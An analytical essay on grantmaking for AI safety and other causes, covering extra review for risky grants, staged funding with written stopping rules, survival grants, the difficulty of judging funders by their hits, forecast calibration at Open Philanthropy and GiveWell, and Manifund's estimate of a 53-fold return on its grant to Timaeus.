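If transformative AI is only a few years away, delaying a grant by several months could waste much of the time in which the project might help. Most grants for training researchers or measuring AI progress also carry little danger. But Coefficient Giving has cut steps from its grantmaking process especially for grants that are clearly above its bar, and that bar measures expected benefit, so a project can be far above it and still have an unacceptable worst case. OpenAI, for example, probably looked far above the bar in 2017.

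Having several funders helps if one of them can spot a danger before another funds the project. But currently, a funder that rejects a project as harmful can't stop others from funding it, and may not tell them why it said no. Funders could share such concerns confidentially, since a warning would be useful even if it weren't binding.

A funder could approve most grants quickly but send a few types to a slower review, such as grants that make AI more capable, spread dangerous biological knowledge, or give an AI company a prominent endorsement. Two assessors with no ties to the grantee would examine each of these grants, and one of them would have to write the best case against it. If 5% of a $1 billion budget went through this review and it took an extra month, $50 million would arrive a month late, a delay worth accepting for a better chance of avoiding one serious disaster.

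## Deciding when to renew or stop, and scoring the portfolio

Careful review limits the harm a bad project can do. Funders can also limit the money wasted on it by paying in stages. They make a small first grant, look at what the grantee has learned, and then decide whether to pay for the rest.

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, give an example from venture capital. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so its expected value is $100 and it isn't worth funding. But suppose one project in ten would pass a test, and those that pass have a 10% chance of success. Spending $110 on a project that passes gives an expected profit of $890. Since only one in ten passes, the test is worth running if it costs less than $89. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor avoids spending $110 on each of the 90% of projects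 that fail the test.

### $5 million at once, or $500,000 first

Suppose a research programme needs $5 million and has a 3% chance of a success that the funder values at $200 million. The funder could pay everything at once, or pay $500,000 and use the early results to decide whether to pay the other $4.5 million. Assume these results look good in 80% of the programmes that would eventually succeed and in 20% of those that would not.

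| | $5 million at once | $500,000, then a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of paying the full amount | 100% | 22% |
| Expected cost | $5 million | $1.5 million |
| Chance of success | 3% | 2.4% |
| Expected value | $6 million | $4.8 million |
| Expected value minus cost | $1 million | $3.3 million |

Staging loses a fifth of the successes but cuts the expected cost by 70%, so a funder could start more than three staged programmes with the money needed for one unstaged programme.

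The funder should continue only if the chance of success is at least 4.5/200, or 2.25%. The $500,000 already spent should not affect the decision. Good early results raise the chance to 11% and bad ones lower it to 0.8%, so the choice is easy if everyone agrees whether the results are good or bad.

The funder should write the stopping rule before paying, because people often won't agree afterwards on whether to stop. Kerr and colleagues observe that large companies struggle to end weak projects because managers fear for their careers, the company can usually find a little more money, and people read a mildly bad result in whatever way suits them. At each round, venture capital firms often bring in a new investor who has no earlier decision to defend. A foundation could similarly ask someone who did not recommend the first grant to review the renewal.

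A useful rule for renewing or stopping a grant specifies a result, a deadline and a judge. For example, a funder might end its support unless an outside laboratory has reproduced the main effect within two years. Asking for a stronger case, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI in 2016, leaves much more room for argument. A funder that never stops projects has good reason to choose safe ones, so being able to stop them makes it easier to start stranger ones.

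Coefficient Giving has sometimes funded work in stages. It made several exploratory grants to promote economic growth in poorer countries, saw early positive signs, and then planned a programme of at least $30 million over three years, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, was some students' side project when it received its first $250,000 in 2019. Coefficient Giving reports that the first MATS cohort had five fellows and that cohorts now have around 100. But Coefficient Giving chose to "bet big from the start" on Resolution. A large initial commitment helps a new organisation recruit quickly, but it gives the funder fewer chances to act on bad news.

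### Stopping too early

Early results are less informative when a programme is slow, as neural network research was until computers became fast enough. Suppose early results look good in only 30% of the programmes that would eventually succeed and in 20% of the others. Bad results should then lower the estimated chance of success only from 3% to 2.6%, which is still above the 2.25% threshold. A funder who stopped anyway would do worse than one who had paid the full $5 million at the start.

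Venture capital shows how a preference for quick tests can change a whole portfolio. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that as early experiments became cheaper, investors moved towards ideas that reveal their prospects quickly. Complex technologies, whose early experiments cost more and reveal less, received a smaller share. A foundation that demands early milestones from every grantee could similarly shift away from research that is harder to test early.

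A small survival grant can guard against this mistake. In the first example, a programme with bad early results has a 0.8% chance of success, too low to justify another $4.5 million. But the funder could pay $100,000 a year for five years to keep a few researchers working until better tools allow a second test. If 80% of good programmes and 5% of bad ones would pass that test, the expected cost is about $750,000, including full funding for any programme that passes. The expected value is about $1.2 million, so the grant is worthwhile. CIFAR's support for neural networks worked much like this, although nobody planned it as a second chance after a failed test.

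Survival grants need stopping rules too, or they will keep funding failed ideas indefinitely. The funder should say in advance what new tool or result would justify a larger grant, and how long it will wait.

Staging also creates what investors call financing risk, the danger that a sound project runs out of money because funders have lost interest in its field. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that this risk is greatest for the most innovative ventures. Convergent tries to avoid it by raising most of an FRO's budget at the start. A foundation that wants to keep the option of stopping can instead set aside the second payment and promise to make it if the project meets the written conditions.

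### How alike good and bad funders look

Stopping rules help with single grants, but a donor also needs to know whether the funder choosing the grants is good. Counting hits is a poor way to judge this. Suppose each of a good funder's grants has a 2% chance of becoming a hit, and each of a poor funder's has a 0.5% chance. The table shows how many hits each funder would get from 100 independent grants.

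| Hits in 100 grants | Good funder (2%) | Poor funder (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 61% |
| One | 27% | 30% |
| Two | 27% | 8% |
| Three or more | 32% | 1% |

The good funder has a 13% chance of no hits, and the poor one has a 39% chance of at least one. If the two kinds of funder are equally common, a funder with exactly one hit is slightly more likely to be poor than good, even though most funders would feature a single famous success most prominently on their website.

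Smaller differences in skill are even harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2% hit rate from a 1% hit rate, a donor would need to compare about 2,300 grants from each of two funders. The Long-Term Future Fund made just over 820 in its whole existence. These figures hold only if everyone agrees which grants were hits and all hits are equally valuable.

Scoring the funder's judgement of each project does not solve the problem either. Kerr and colleagues compared the scores that partners at a successful venture capital firm gave companies when the firm first invested with the eventual returns, and found a correlation of only 0.1. The firm had already rejected most applicants, so it may have been good at spotting hopeless ones, but it could hardly predict which of the companies it funded would succeed.

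### Scoring forecasts and reasons

A funder can learn sooner from its forecasts about ordinary events, such as whether a grantee will hire a team or finish an experiment on time. Open Philanthropy began recording such forecasts in early 2016 (Open Philanthropy, *Internal Forecasts*). *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that its staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

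Prieto used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, modestly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

Its forecasts were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events it considered 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. They were less well calibrated at the extremes. Events that staff thought more than 90% likely happened only a little over half the time, although there were just eight of these, and events with an average forecast of 6% happened 12% of the time. Staff were much weaker at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, perhaps because they spent only seconds or minutes on most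 forecasts.

These results may overstate the staff's forecasting skill, because staff usually scored their own predictions and chose what to predict. Only 13% of the forecasts had horizons of four years or more, and hits often take longer than that. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and that even precise ones can be hard to check later.

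GiveWell made the same kind of error with much safer grants. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts, 198 of which had results. Unlikely events happened somewhat more often than staff expected, and likely ones somewhat less often. For example, events with an average forecast of 17% happened 25% of the time. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timing. It publishes the forecasts for individual grants, so outsiders can check them.

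A funder that is well calibrated about hiring and deadlines may still be bad at recognising hits. Testing whether the hits it forecasts at 2% happen 2% of the time would take as many grants as judging it by its number of hits. Ordinary forecasts are most useful when they are about the results named in a stopping rule, because accuracy there directly improves renewal decisions.

Reasons recorded at the time are also useful. In 2015 Open Philanthropy wrote publicly that Lewis Bollard, then only a couple of years out of law school, might lack the experience to lead its farm animal work, so it is hard to dismiss the hire as a choice that looked safe all along. Written reasons can also count against a funder, as with David Baker's grant, where the hit came from the safer part of the work. An outside panel could judge old decisions by reading the grant proposals and the funder's reasons without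 knowing what happened next, which would help it credit sensible gambles that failed and identify careless ones that worked.

### Manifund's 53-fold return

Another early measure is whether a funder backed a project before others did. Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023. Manifund (2026) calculates what that grant would be worth if Timaeus were a startup.

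Timaeus raised $599,700 from all donors in 2023. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million that Resolution received in 2026, or $32 million, which is about 53 times what Timaeus raised. At that multiple, the $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting. This estimate depends heavily on the 20% share, which Manifund calls conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus.

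| Share of Resolution's grant credited to Timaeus | Return on 2023 money | Value of Manifund's $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 times | $1.9 million |
| 10% | 27 times | $3.8 million |
| 20% | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| 50% | 133 times | $19.1 million |

The grant repays the whole regranting budget only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit. If only Resolution's firm funding of $108 million counts, even 20% of the credit gives $5.15 million, just short of the budget.

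The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a startup sells new shares, each earlier investor owns a smaller part of the company. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same percentage of its "impact equity" every year. If that was 20%, the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would each have cut Manifund's stake by a fifth, leaving 0.8³, or 51%, of the original. The return would then be 27-fold and the stake worth $3.9 million.

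More importantly, the money a project raises later measures what other funders think of it. Resolution's grant shows that Coefficient Giving had high hopes for it, but the return would still be 53-fold if the research never made any AI system safer. Manifund's estimate of a tenfold return on its grants to Apollo Research has a similar weakness, because it is based on a later investment round of about $20 million.

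The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without Manifund's grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, says that Manifund's money let the research start months earlier. That benefit is perhaps important in a fast-moving field, but it is much smaller than being responsible for a fifth of Resolution.

One commenter on Manifund's calculation suggested that large funders should repay small ones who had backed the same project earlier. This would reward speed and stop small funders from holding back in the hope that a large one will pay. It would also encourage small funders to choose projects they expect Coefficient Giving to like. That would discourage contrarian bets, because the best of them may go years without attracting a large funder.

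### What the published reviews show

Coefficient Giving has published little independent evidence about its results. In 2019 it was building a team to evaluate its impact. The work produced one major case study that year, which stayed internal because it relied on frank conversations with grantees and others (Karnofsky, *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*). A year later, Coefficient Giving had "temporarily deprioritized" the work to concentrate on finding new causes (Karnofsky 2021, *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*).

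Its leaders have since been confident about its AI safety grants. Alexander Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the early bets "have aged really well". Berger has good reason to say that Open Philanthropy foresaw how important AI would become. But a correct forecast about AI doesn't show that the grants made it safer, and Berger is not the best judge of the record of a fund he runs.

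Coefficient Giving has done better where results arrive quickly. Its *Going Bigger* (2026) reviews ten grants to groups that raise money for effective charities. The groups raised about $14 million in 2025. After adjusting for the quality of the charities and for what donors would have given anyway, the return was about five times the cost. Staff compared the results with their original forecasts when deciding which grants to renew. Alignment research has no equivalent of money raised, but funders could still write forecasts for alignment grants and publish a comparison with what happened.

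An outsider wrote the most useful review of the Long-Term Future Fund. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) relied mostly on internet searches to judge 23 grants worth $803,650, at least two years after the fund had made them.

| Judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
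| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Nearly half the grants met or exceeded expectations, but more than a third of the money went to projects whose results Sempere could not judge. Some of these projects had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Sempere left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest, and kept most individual assessments private to avoid hurting grantees.

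Readers disagreed about whether the success rate was too low or suspiciously high for a fund that was supposed to take risks. The categories can't settle this, because they don't measure how valuable each success was. One grant could have produced 99% of the benefit and still counted as one of the six in the top row. Robert Miles's YouTube videos explaining AI alignment went from about 20,000 views each to an average of 107,000 after a $39,000 grant, but view counts don't show whether the videos led anyone to do useful research.

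Peter Hurford tried to find out how often hits-based giving works. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500, later raised to $2,000, for a study of large foundations and aid agencies. The study would have compared five hits-based funders with five that relied on strong evidence, and judges would have ranked 40 of their grants without knowing who had made them. Hurford dropped the project in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000. The study would also have considered only each funder's ten largest grants, so it would have missed a hit as cheap as Katharine McCormick's $40,000 for the contraceptive pill.

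A funder could make such a study possible by publishing every grant, including the failures, with its forecasts and reasons. It could then pay outsiders to review a random sample each year. But if ten of 500 grants were hits, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about a third of the time, so the reviewers would also need to search the whole list for possible hits. They would also need to ask people with no stake in the funder's reputation how much difference each grant had made.
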